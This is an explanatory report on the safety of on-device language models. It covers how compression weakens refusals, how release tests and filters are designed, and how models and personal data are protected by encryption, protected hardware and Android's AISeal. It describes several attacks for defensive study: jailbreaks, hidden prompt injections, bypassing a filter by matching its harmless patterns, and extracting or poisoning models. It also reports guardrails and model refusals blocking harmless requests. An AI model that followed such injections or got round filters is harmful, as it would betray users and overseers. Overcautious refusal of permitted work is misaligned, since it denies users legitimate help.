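The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change. None of the 8-bit versions did either, after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

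Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise, shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error seemed to reverse the effect. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors a conversion makes, so two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently.

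This may be why Kadadekar found that an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused far fewer harmful requests, while Kaya's AWQ version complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. The two studies also used different prompts and software.

None of these studies tested Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or Apple's system model. Apple trains its model to work with 2-bit rounding, and the high rates for LLM-QAT at 2 bits come from an older open model with different training. Those rates are a reason to test Apple's model, but they can't be used to predict the result.

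### A test for each device release

A release test has to make two comparisons. Comparing the compressed model with its full-precision original shows what compression changed, and comparing it with the version already on devices shows what users will notice. A vendor could organise the test in six steps:

1. **Choose the prompts and limits in advance.** The set should include ordinary tasks, harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look harmful, and messages with hidden instructions, in every supported language.
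2. **Install the exact file that users will receive.** It should have the same hash as the signed release and run with the same adapters, instructions and settings. When Chen and colleagues altered only the settings that control how the model picks tokens, the uncompressed Llama 2 complied with between 18% and 30% of harmful requests.
3. **Run it on each type of chip.** Testers should include every variant that the vendor ships.
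4. **Run it with the filters off, then on.** The first run shows what the model would do if someone got past the filters. The second shows what users will get, including harmless requests that the filters block.
5. **Count broken and repaired cases separately.** The results should be split by language, feature and type of harm.
6. **Have people read the most serious broken cases.** One new answer that explains how to make a weapon can matter more than a hundred clumsier summaries.

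The third step matters most when a vendor compresses the model separately for each chip. Kaya ran the uncompressed models in two different runtimes and found no significant difference, so the hardware may matter little if the weights are identical. But different 4-bit files of one model behaved differently. Some software rounds the weights only as it loads them, as in the *AGENTQ* demonstration, so a test on a server can miss behavior that appears on the phone.

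The fourth step prevents a strong filter from hiding a weaker model. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) found that safety fell substantially when they removed the checks around a small language model. If a new version does much worse with the filters off but looks unchanged with them on, users have lost one of two layers of protection. App developers may be unable to run this comparison on a system model whose filters they can't switch off.

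Some verdicts change by chance, which complicates the fifth step. Even Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates hardly moved. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an update did harm. Testers can run a nearly identical version, such as an 8-bit copy, to estimate how many verdicts would change anyway. They can then check whether the new version breaks significantly more cases than it repairs.

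In a test of 1,000 messages, the new version of the scam detector would correct 40 of the old version's errors and introduce 30 new ones. If each of these 70 changes were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, the difference between the two counts would typically vary by about √70, or 8, so a lead of 10 could easily be luck. With 10,000 messages and the same rates, the lead would be 100 and the typical variation about 26, so the improvement would almost certainly be real.

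Detecting rare failures requires even larger tests. If a model passes all 300 harmful prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 in about one test out of 20. Passing 3,000 prompts would lower that limit to 0.1%. Neither result applies to attacks unlike those in the test set.

Tests of this size are practical on real devices. Testing two versions with 5,000 prompts and two filter settings requires 20,000 answers from each type of phone. At the speed Google reports for Gemma 4 E2B on a Samsung S26 Ultra, a 100-token answer takes about two seconds to write, so one phone could finish in about 11 hours and ten phones in just over an hour. People would take longer to read the serious failures.

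Kadadekar also proposes a quicker first check, which measures how much a model's refusals have changed in wording and length. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and marked 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But he set the cutoffs using these same versions, so a vendor would have to adjust them for its own models before using the check to decide which versions to test first.

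## Filters on what the model reads and writes

Even a model that passes every release test will sometimes answer a request it should refuse, so vendors add other protections. Filters, the best known of these, let some harmful text through and block some harmless text. Each platform has its own rules about who may loosen them.

### Five layers around one request

If someone asks a writing app to draft a letter threatening a neighbour, the model may refuse because of its safety training. The weights contain this protection, so it still works when someone runs the model without the vendor's software, but compression or further training can weaken it. To preserve the model's refusals when training an adapter for Gemini Nano, Google adds safety examples suited to the app's purpose, according to Zhang and Couque.

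An input filter can stop a request before the model starts work, which also saves time and battery. But it checks only the request, and a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer. An output filter checks the answer, so it can detect a threatening letter, for example, however the user asked for it. This filter can only check text the model has already written, so an app that displays text as the model generates it may show the first lines before the filter blocks them.

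The programming interface can limit what users can request and what the model can return. If an app has only "shorten" and "correct spelling" buttons, users can't ask for a new letter, though they could still paste in a threatening one and have its spelling corrected. Apple's guided generation lets a developer specify the form of the answer, for example by restricting the model to one of five categories so that it can't write a threat.

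The remaining layer is the contract. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a clause in which developers agree to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them. Users also accept terms for Apple Intelligence, and Apple reserves the right to suspend anyone who violates them. Such terms let Apple act only after the fact, and only if it finds out about the letter, which is harder when the model runs offline.

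### Apple's guardrails

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Harmful text gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Layering works best if the layers have different weaknesses. If a vendor trained the model's refusals and its filter on similar examples, both may miss the same unusual wording.

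The guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to tools, and then check the output. When they block something, the app gets an error. Apple's support staff have said only that the error means "sensitive or unsafe content".

What the user sees depends on the app. Apple advises developers to ignore the error if the feature started without a user request, since the user isn't waiting for anything. If the user asked for an answer, the app should explain that it can't process the request or offer an alternative. Apple's Image Playground, which generates pictures, lets people undo the prompt that caused the error.

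The guardrails blocked many harmless requests during testing in 2025. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer reported that the model would give the population of New York but not of Sweden. Another developer, writing in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, got errors on more than half of his questions about camping, including how to purify water. A third got errors when asking for the capitals of real countries, but not for the capital of Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. The next beta fixed that problem.

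An Apple engineer apologised in the same thread and asked developers for examples, along with their language and region, because these settings influence the guardrails. The engineer also pointed to the permissive content transformations setting, which turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising news. This makes sense because a summary of a murder report contains nothing that readers couldn't find in the report.

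The model may still refuse with this setting on. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, Apple's staff advise developers to handle guardrail errors and refusals separately. A refusal can include an explanation, which may offer clues but is less reliable than an error message.

The permissive setting also covers only plain text. In August 2026 the developer of a snooker app found that the guardrails blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a question about a professional player. As the developer explains in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the permissive setting fixed this for an ordinary written answer but not when the app asked for structured data to fill in a player card, because guided generation always uses the default guardrails.

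The separate errors for guardrail blocks and model refusals can show which layer changed after an update. Version 26.4 loosened the guardrails, yet *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* reports that the model's refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of one developer's requests. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* describes guardrail errors that began around the release of 26.5, on requests that had worked weeks earlier. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists no new model for 26.5, so if that report is right, Apple probably changed the guardrails or other software around the model. Neither complaint shows how many apps had the same problem.

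Guardrails against harmful content can't cover every danger in a particular app. For example, a model that invents bagel recipes might include nuts, which a filter for violence or hate wouldn't flag. Apple suggests adding an allergy warning or a setting for dietary restrictions to such an app. For a quiz app, it suggests a list of banned keywords or a classifier that the developer trains.

Apple also trained its model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's prompt. Developers can therefore add safety rules to the instructions, but must never put text from users or other untrusted sources there. Apple says that the method is "not bulletproof".

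### AICore and Windows

Google says much less about the filters in AICore. Zhang and Couque (2024) don't list the blocked subjects or mention a setting for developers. They say the filters work "without any loss in quality", but that can't be true for someone whose harmless request the filters block.

Microsoft publishes more detailed rules for Phi Silica and the other models it offers to Windows apps. Its filter scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The violence category includes descriptions of weapons, so a news report could score above zero. Developers can set a separate limit for each category, and different limits for the prompt and the response. A counselling app could let users write about self-harm while keeping a strict limit on the model's responses.

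The default limit is "medium", which allows content scored from 0 to 3, and "low" allows only 0 and 1. Microsoft's documentation lists the "high" setting as unavailable, but its sample code uses that setting for sexual content in prompts. It also lists content scored 3 as both allowed by default and currently blocked by Windows. Developers whose apps handle such content will have to test where the limit is.

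| | Apple | AICore | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter blocks | Input and output classed as sensitive or unsafe | Input and output that fail Google's safety checks | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm above a set score |
| What a developer can relax | The guardrails, for plain-text answers only | Google describes no setting | Unclear above the default |
| What a developer can tighten | Instructions, keyword lists and the app's own classifier | The app's own checks | The limit for each category, and the app's own checks |
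| What the user sees | The app's message, or nothing if the feature started by itself | The app's message | The app's message |

Microsoft also mentions a default block list in its guidance for Windows developers and recommends writing answers to controversial prompts in advance. A user then gets a considered reply instead of an error.

### LiteLMGuard

Developers who bring their own model need a filter that fits on the device alongside the model. Many well-known filters are language models with 7 billion parameters or more. At 16 bits per weight, such a filter would take up at least 14 GB, far more than the model it protected.

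*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with only 15 million parameters, which would take up about 60 MB even at 32 bits per weight. It classifies each prompt by whether the model should answer it. The researchers first tried keyword lists, but these failed on unfamiliar wording. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create a set of answerable and unanswerable prompts, and trained seven candidate classifiers on it. The best was based on ELECTRA, an older and much smaller kind of language model.

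ELECTRA classified 97.75% of the prompts in the team's test data correctly. It missed at most 2.9% of the prompts it should have blocked and wrongly blocked at most 2.9% of the others.

Next, the team ran seven small open models on phones with and without the filter. They used two outside collections of 50 and 120 harmful instructions, and sent each instruction directly and inside two kinds of jailbreak. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of the direct requests. The filter reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average across the models, and it stopped every attempt that used one of the two jailbreaks.

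Across all these tests, LiteLMGuard detected about 94% of the harmful prompts. Only ShieldGemma, a far larger filter from Google, did better. LiteLMGuard added an average delay of about 135 milliseconds, and the average was no higher even on the Samsung S21, a 2021 phone. Someone waiting two seconds for a summary would hardly notice the delay.

But the outside collections contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false alarms comes from the team's own dataset, where the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Real users' messages are more varied, and the filter may do worse on them.

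LiteLMGuard doesn't depend on the model it protects, so it can help when an attacker has built a model that stops refusing harmful requests once compressed. It wouldn't stop Egashira and colleagues' attacks with insecure code or a planted brand name, because the user's requests in those attacks are harmless and LiteLMGuard doesn't check the answers. A user who wants harmful answers can also run the same model in an app without the filter.

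### SAFESHIELD

In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues described SAFESHIELD, which combines existing filters into a system of four stages:

1. The input check compares the request with patterns for harmless questions and lets any match through. It rejects other requests if they match a pattern for harmful ones or if Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects an attempt to manipulate the model.
2. The system works out what the user wants and chooses how to handle it. If a message suggests a risk of self-harm, for example, the model gets special instructions.
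3. It searches a collection of documents for passages that could support the answer.
4. The output check looks for harmful content in the answer. It also asks the model for several versions to see whether they agree, and compares the answer with any passages from the third stage.

The order of the rules in the first stage reduces false alarms, but it also means that anyone who learned the patterns for harmless questions could try to get a harmful request through by wording it to match one.

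The team tested the system around Qwen3 4B with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

| Protection | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 69.0% | 1.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit | 52.0% | 0% |
| SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 10.5% |

SAFESHIELD blocked 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model did by itself, but also 9 points more of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, using the same model, blocked fewer harmful requests than the model did by itself, so adding a filter system doesn't automatically make a model safer.

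Another test used 400 harmful prompts. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 15.75% of them, while SAFESHIELD let through only one harmful answer. Without the input check, the failure rate was 6.75%. Removing the output check did not change the failure rate, because the input check had already stopped almost all of these blunt requests.

Output filtering was harder. SAFESHIELD correctly handled 83% of the team's mixed set of 600 scenarios, but only 70% of those that required judging whether an answer was safe to release. Its mistakes included comparisons between social groups and prejudice presented as science, which require more judgement than recognising a request for help making a bomb.

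The system took an average of 297 milliseconds on the 400 harmful prompts and 917 milliseconds on an ordinary question about the capital of France. The harmful prompts took less time mostly because the system rejected them before the model had written anything. Zhou and colleagues do not report memory use or any test on a phone. Comparing several versions of an answer could be slow on a phone. If a phone takes about two seconds to write a short answer, five extra ones would take about 10 seconds.

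SAFESHIELD also logs each decision, with the rule and evidence behind it. The log helps a developer find which stage went wrong, but the team's sample entries include the user's full prompt, which is a privacy risk. AICore avoids this risk by keeping no record.

### How often a blocked request is harmful

The SAFESHIELD test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On a real phone, nearly all requests are harmless, so a larger share of the blocked requests would be harmless than in the test.

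Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked requests, or about 9%, are harmful.

In the next table, the share of harmful requests stays at 1 in 1,000 and the filter varies. The last row uses SAFESHIELD's rates from the 400-prompt test.

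| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Blocks per 100,000 requests | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 88% | 10.5% | 10,578 | 0.8% |

Catching more harmful requests barely changes the share of blocks that are correct, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it a great deal. The share also depends on how many of an app's requests are harmful. If 1 request in 20 were harmful, about 83% of the first filter's blocks would be correct.

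A vendor shouldn't treat a single block as evidence that someone meant harm, because in the example that inference would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. False alarms also annoy ordinary users. A person who makes 20 harmless requests a day would get one about every five days. If the input and output filters each wrongly blocked a different 1% of harmless requests, false alarms would happen twice as often.

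### Android System SafetyCore

Some filters check what other people send instead of what a model writes. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* describes a system service for Android 9 and later that any app can use to protect people from unwanted content. Google Messages uses the service to look for nudity in pictures.

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found that someone with access to the image model that Google ships can defeat it. When they wrote, Google Messages was the only app using the SafetyCore service, but they expected WhatsApp and others to adopt it.

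The app controls when to request a check and what to do with the result. Google Messages blurs a flagged picture and, according to 9to5Google, lets the recipient read about the harm such images can do, block the sender and choose whether to view the picture. Before someone sends or forwards a nude picture, the app reminds them of the risks and asks them to confirm. Apple has a similar feature, Communication Safety, for iMessage.

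Google announced the warnings before most people received SafetyCore, but it didn't mention that a separate app would power them, as Android Authority noted. In February 2025 many users complained that an app they hadn't installed had appeared on their phones. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reports that the app had no settings or screen of its own, and that it had more than a billion installations and an average rating of 2.4 stars.

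Users worried that Google was searching their pictures. Google denied this in The Hacker News' *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification* (2025), saying that SafetyCore classifies content on the phone to help users detect unwanted content. It added that SafetyCore does this only when an app requests it as part of an optional feature.

The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android known for strict privacy, supported Google on the main point. In a statement quoted by the Consumer Rights Wiki, they said SafetyCore doesn't report anything to Google or anyone else, and that Google Messages works without it. Scanning that does report to others raises separate problems (see the section on monitoring).

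Google could have avoided much of the alarm by telling people before the app arrived. The warnings are off by default for adults, so a billion phones received a classifier that many of their owners had no immediate use for. But anyone who later turned on the warnings already had the software.

### Who chooses the rules

The rules for the nudity warnings depend on the user's age. Google turns the warnings on for children with supervised accounts, who can't turn them off, though a parent can through Google's Family Link app. Unsupervised teenagers aged 13 to 17 also start with the warnings on but can turn them off in their account settings. Adults have to turn them on themselves. These rules apply only when the user is signed in to a Google account in Google Messages.

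Other filters give the choice to other people:

| Who | What they can choose | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | What the system's filter blocks and how far others may relax it | Models that users or apps bring themselves |
| Developer | Apple's permissive setting, Microsoft's limits, extra checks in the app | The filters in AICore |
| Parent | A supervised child's nudity warnings | Apps that don't use SafetyCore |
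| Administrator | Whether a company's or school's devices may use certain local models | What the system's filter blocks |
| Owner | Nudity warnings for adults, which apps to install, in some cases whether to keep a model | What the system's filter blocks |

Administrators can set policies that turn off features of Gemini Nano in Chrome and of Apple Intelligence for whole groups of devices, but these policies don't let a school, for example, block violent stories while allowing summaries. Disabling the model in Chrome also disables the scam detection that relies on it.

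Such a policy applies only to the product it names. A student whose school has disabled Gemini Nano in Chrome could still use an app with its own model, unless the school also controls which apps students can install. Apple's terms also allow it to change age restrictions or disable parts of Apple Intelligence at any time without notice.

### Filters the owner can't turn off

A locked filter makes the most sense when it protects someone other than the person who wants to remove it. A parent may own the phone that a child uses, for example. A lock would also prevent a fraudster on the telephone from talking a victim through turning off a scam warning. Developers also benefit from knowing that the system's filter will be on, especially if they can't afford to build their own.

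Owners cannot correct a locked filter when it is wrong. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer described testing an app on his own journal and getting a guardrail error on an entry about a violent crime against a friend. He called this censorship, even if well meant, and argued that people need to discuss unsafe things to keep themselves and others safe. An owner could reasonably want help with a diary like that, and nobody else needs protection from it.

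Locking a filter on does little to stop a determined person, who can download an open-weight model instead. It mainly stops people who would misuse a model already on their phone but wouldn't bother to install another. How much harm this prevents depends on how many such people there are, which is hard to estimate, but the filter's false alarms affect everyone who uses the feature.

Apple's permissive setting, which only the developer can currently choose, could be a compromise if owners could turn it on for their own diaries and documents. But it is broader than its name suggests, because the snooker app used it to answer a new question, not just to summarise existing text. An owner who turned it on could therefore ask for anything, and only the model's own refusals would limit the answers. A safer version would have to check that the answer adds nothing harmful to what was already in the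 owner's text.

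## Protecting the model and personal data on the device

A filter that the owner can't turn off helps only while nobody can replace or bypass it. After installation, the filters, the model and the software that connects them all need protection from tampering. The maker may also want to keep the weights secret from competitors, and the user wants the messages and photos that the model reads to stay private.

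Protecting the model and protecting personal data involve different adversaries, because the device has to hide the model's weights from the phone's owner and the user's data from everyone except the owner.

### From storage to the AI chip

Suppose a company sells an app that identifies birds, using a model it trained on its own photographs. Android's sandbox keeps other apps out of this app's private files, but it doesn't stop a competitor from buying the app, copying it to a computer and unpacking it.

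Even if the company encrypts the model file, anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights in memory while the model runs. A design that shields only the main processor's memory also leaves the weights exposed when the graphics processor or AI chip takes over the calculation.

Integrity checks have similar gaps. Android verifies its own code when the phone starts, but a model downloaded later needs a separate check. If the app compares the model's hash with the signed hash only during loading, it won't detect later changes in memory. An attacker may not need to change the model, since making the app skip a filter can be easier than finding the right weights to alter among billions.

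### What attackers have achieved

Huang and colleagues describe attacks that need very different kinds of access:

| Access | Result |
|---|---|
| A copy of the app | Researchers read unencrypted models directly. Using similar public models, one team fooled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps |
| The app running on the attacker's own phone | Several tools copied models from memory after the app had decrypted them |
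| A power monitor attached to a phone | Researchers worked out a model's architecture without adding any code to the phone |
| The ability to replace the model or repackage the app | Researchers made models misbehave on chosen inputs while ordinary inputs still worked |
| Influence over the training data | A poisoned model kept its accuracy but used more energy and ran more slowly |

The fourth attack harms other people only if the attacker can get the altered app or model onto their phones. The last attack depends on the hardware. Some AI chips save energy by skipping zeros in the calculation, and the poisoned model uses more energy on those chips because it produces fewer zeros. A chip without that feature may run the poisoned model normally.

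By 2021, researchers had shown that many of these attacks needed little skill. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, published that year, Sun and colleagues built a tool that recognised model files inside apps by their names and contents, which is enough when a developer leaves the model unprotected. They built another that can get past encryption by finding decrypted models in memory.

Results from a later tool, THEMIS, indirectly indicate how many apps remain open to tampering. THEMIS adds a hidden mark to the model in an existing app by reading the model, changing some weights and putting it back. It succeeded with 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, or 81%. The other apps resisted repackaging or decrypted their models in an unfamiliar way. An attacker with the same ability could have altered the 327 models for a harmful purpose, though the 81% applies only to the apps tested.

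Two reviews from 2026 cover the research but don't count how many apps are unprotected. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. Half of the defences addressed model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to fool a model, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

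In a review published two months later, Huang and colleagues count three obfuscation tools as defences against such inputs, because an attacker who can't read the model finds it harder to calculate what will fool it. This protection is incomplete, since researchers have also fooled apps by collecting their answers and training a substitute model. Most of the research in the July review concerns image classification, so it gives limited guidance on protecting a language model.

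### Encryption, obfuscation, authorisation and watermarking

The next table compares the main defences. In each row after the first, the overhead is the one Huang and colleagues report from tests of a single research tool. The tools protected different models, so the figures show what kind of overhead to expect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Defence | Cost | Adversary it stops |
|---|---|---|
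| Encrypting the file | Time to decrypt it when the app loads the model | Someone who only unpacks the app |
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2 to 59.8 MB more storage | Someone who unpacks the app and tries to read the model |
| Authorisation (MMGuard) | 50% to 69% longer to start, or 449 milliseconds on average | Someone who moves the model to another app or alters it, but can't defeat the app's checks |
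| Watermarking (THEMIS) | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy | None, but it can help to prove theft afterwards |
| Whole model in protected hardware (TZ-LLM) | 5.2% to 28.3% longer before the first token, then 1.3% to 4.9% slower | Someone who controls the operating system |
| Split model with disguised weights (ARROWCLOAK) | 46% more than a split model without the disguise | Someone who controls the operating system and studies the exposed part |

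Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand without changing its answers. ModelObfuscator renames the parts, hides the weights inside custom code and adds layers and connections that don't affect the result. Researchers then showed that someone who watched the model run could undo much of this obfuscation. A successor, DynaMO, mixes operations together so that the correct values appear only when certain pairs of them run. With DynaMO, the share of weights that an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, but memory use rose by 28.1%, which would add about 560 MB for a language model that needs 2 GB.

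Any obfuscated model has this weakness, because it must still perform the original calculation when the app runs, and an attacker can run the same app and watch the calculation.

Authorisation ties a model to one app. MMGuard derives a key from the app's signature and packs the weights so they work only with that key. At startup, it also compares the model's hash with the expected one and stops the app if they differ. This can protect customers if someone else tampers with their model file. But the code that makes the key and checks the hash runs on the phone, so an attacker who owns the phone can study and alter it. MMGuard's automatic protection also worked for only 37 of the 43 apps tested.

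To watermark a model, the owner changes a few weights so that it gives unusual answers to secret test inputs. If a rival's bird app gives the same answers, the company has evidence that the rival copied its model. The company can run this test without opening the rival's app. However, the rival may be able to destroy the evidence by converting the model to another format or by changing the model's answers before the app displays them. Watermarking with THEMIS reduced accuracy most when the tool lacked labelled data.

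### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of the device that the hardware blocks the main operating system from accessing. The best-known version on phones is TrustZone, which divides an Arm processor into a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world for trusted software. A model in the secure world can stay secret even from someone who has taken over Android.

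Language models are hard to run in the secure world because it traditionally has little memory and its software can't easily use the AI chip. TZ-LLM expands the secure memory when a request needs it and includes a small driver for the chip. It also protects the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, which an attacker could otherwise use to learn about the user's text. If the slowdowns in the table applied to the Samsung S26 Ultra speeds given earlier, a 100-token summary of a 1,000-token page would take less than a fifth of a second longer. The protection therefore needn't be too slow for daily use.

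Most app developers can't use TrustZone, though. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues explain in *AnBridge* that phone makers hesitate to allow outside code into the secure world, because one faulty program there can endanger everything else on the phone. Makers accept few programs, and only after thorough testing.

### Splitting a model

If a whole model doesn't fit in protected memory, a developer can protect only the most sensitive part and run the rest at full speed on the ordinary graphics processor. One tool, NNSplitter, protects 0.002% of the weights, which would be 60,000 in a model with 3 billion. Without those weights, the exposed model's accuracy falls to 10%. Another tool, TensorShield, ran up to 25 times as fast as earlier methods that used protected hardware, but it first had to profile each type of hardware, which took 23 to 85 minutes.

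An attacker can learn more from the exposed part than its designers expected. Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, which usually changes the weights only slightly. A developer may disguise the private weights before sending them to the graphics processor, then correct the results inside the protected area. An attack called ArrowMatch treats groups of these weights as vectors and compares their directions with those in the public model. If the disguise leaves the directions nearly intact, the attacker can match each group to its public counterpart and recover the private weights.

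ARROWCLOAK, from the same team as ArrowMatch, randomises the directions. Undoing the randomisation inside the protected area takes about 41% of total running time, so the developer loses much of the speed that made splitting the model attractive.

A split that protects the weights may not protect the user's data. The exposed layers process intermediate results calculated from the user's text or photo, which can reveal private information. The developer has to consider both risks when choosing the split.

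### Protected virtual machines

Android 13, released in August 2022, added another kind of trusted execution environment, the protected virtual machine, which doesn't require phone makers to trust the code inside it. It runs its own small operating system, and Android can't read its memory. The virtual machine can't read Android's memory either, so malicious code inside it can't take over Android.

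The processor's privilege levels let Android protect a virtual machine's memory from the Linux kernel. According to the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture*, apps and most of Android run at level 0, the least privileged, and the kernel runs at level 1. The kernel can normally read every app's memory, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can too. Android's protected kernel-based virtual machine (pKVM) is a hypervisor, a program that manages virtual machines. It runs at level 2, where it can block the kernel from accessing a protected machine's memory. It also blocks access by other chips that read memory directly.

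When a protected machine starts, its firmware verifies the software before running it. According to Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, that software can be Microdroid, a miniature version of Android from Google. Farina and colleagues put its size at about 15 MB. Each machine also gets a lasting key for encrypting stored data. The design relies on pKVM being correct, but pKVM is easier to check than the kernel, which has more than 20 million lines of code. Google's *Android Security* reports that pKVM has earned a demanding security certification (see the section on what a device can prove).

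Android still controls when a protected machine runs and how much memory it gets. An attacker who has taken over Android can therefore shut the machine down or, according to Android Open Source Project documentation, prevent it from ever running. This lets the attacker stop a safety filter inside the machine from working, but not rewrite it. An app should block the text when the filter doesn't return an answer, but an attacker who controls the app can remove that rule.

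Farina and colleagues also do not try to protect against side channels, such as timing, or faulty code inside the protected machine. A model that follows malicious instructions in a message will still follow them inside a protected machine.

The AnBridge tool helps developers move existing AI code into a protected machine while leaving the rest of the app in ordinary Android. The protected code can use the network, storage and screen only through the app. On a Pixel 7 Pro, downloading a file this way took 2% to 5% longer when the code made one large request, and 24% to 31% longer when it made many small ones.

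Reading from storage slowed down much more. A protected machine read a 50 MB file at 74 MB per second with Android's existing method and 167 MB per second with AnBridge, compared with 742 MB per second outside the machine. At these speeds, the 2.58 GB file of Gemma 4 E2B would take about 35, 15 and 3.5 seconds to load, respectively. The team didn't try anything that large. It gave the machine 250 MB of memory, and the image classifier in one of its two demonstration apps was only 146 KB. Newer phones may do better, but based on this test, a vendor can't expect a language model to perform as well inside a protected machine as outside it.

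The arrangement also gives new data only limited privacy, because the protected machine secures the weights and the data that stays inside it, but not data that passes through ordinary Android. If the bird app takes a photo in Android and sends it to the protected machine, an attacker who controls Android can copy the photo on the way in and read the bird's name on the way out.

### What AISeal protects now

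Google's AISeal system uses pKVM to protect the data that AI assistants collect about their users. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reported in May that Android 17 would introduce AISeal. Google gave the details on 7 October.

*Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a "secure vault" for an index that connects a user's emails, messages and calendar. Such an index is an attractive target because it gathers data that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from many apps. The vault keeps the index in an encrypted database. Google uses its own AppSearch, and phone makers can substitute another database.

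The storage part has begun to reach phones. elbalad.news' *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, an Arabic-language press report, says Google hasn't named the phone models or published a detailed schedule. MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro chip supports AISeal, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips will too. Whether the assistant on a phone with a supported chip already uses the vault depends on what the phone's maker has built.

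Google still plans to run models inside the vault through AICore, run agents there and give the vault direct access to the AI chip, but it has set no dates. Until the model runs inside the vault, an assistant that summarises the user's week presumably has to take the calendar entries out and process them in ordinary Android. Without direct access to the chip, a model in the vault would have to run on slower hardware or send part of its work outside.

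In the finished design, the assistant would search the database and write the summary inside the vault, and outbound controls would let only the "final, intended answer" leave. These controls could stop software from exporting the whole calendar. It would be harder to stop the noodle recipe attack described earlier, in which a hidden instruction makes the agent add password reset codes to a shopping list. The codes would be part of the answer, so a control would have to detect that the user hadn't asked for them.

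The services in the vault also share one virtual machine, which saves memory and battery power. pKVM separates virtual machines from each other, but not programs inside the same one. Ang and Jiang say that internal access controls separate those programs. A flaw in those controls could let one assistant read data meant for another even if pKVM worked perfectly.

Google designed the vault to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over all of Android, but it can protect only the data inside it. The original emails are still in the email app, and the user reads them on an ordinary screen. AISeal can keep the assistant's index from becoming an easier target than the apps it draws on, but it doesn't make those apps safer.

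### Whom the protection serves

Hiding a model's weights from a phone's owner mainly benefits the company that made the model. The protection uses the phone's memory and battery power, and sometimes slows the model's answers. The company may still have a fair claim to it, since without it a rival could sell a copy of the model the day after its release. Open weights such as Gemma's are already public, so only the model's integrity and the user's privacy need protection.

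Keeping the weights secret can also help protect the device's owner. If a model has been trained further on the owner's data, a thief who copies the weights may be able to tell whether particular data was used, and so learn something about the owner. An attacker who can read the weights can also more easily design messages or pictures that fool other people's copies of the model. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because attackers can train substitute models on the original's answers.

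But hiding the weights also hinders people who look for flaws on the public's behalf. Agyemang and colleagues examined Apple's models after copying them from devices and firmware, and Guyomard and colleagues needed SafetyCore's image model to show how someone could defeat it. If vendors seal their models completely, users will have to rely more on what vendors choose to publish. A vendor could reduce this reliance by giving independent researchers access to the models under an agreement.

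For personal data, the adversary is usually a thief or malicious software, and the owner's interest in protection is much clearer. Even then, the owner doesn't decide which data the system protects or who may read it. In November 2026, the messaging service Signal began blocking AI assistants from reading users' conversations off the screen, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). Signal argued that confidential computing, which processes data on protected hardware, doesn't solve the problem because the platform provider still chooses which privacy guarantees to offer.

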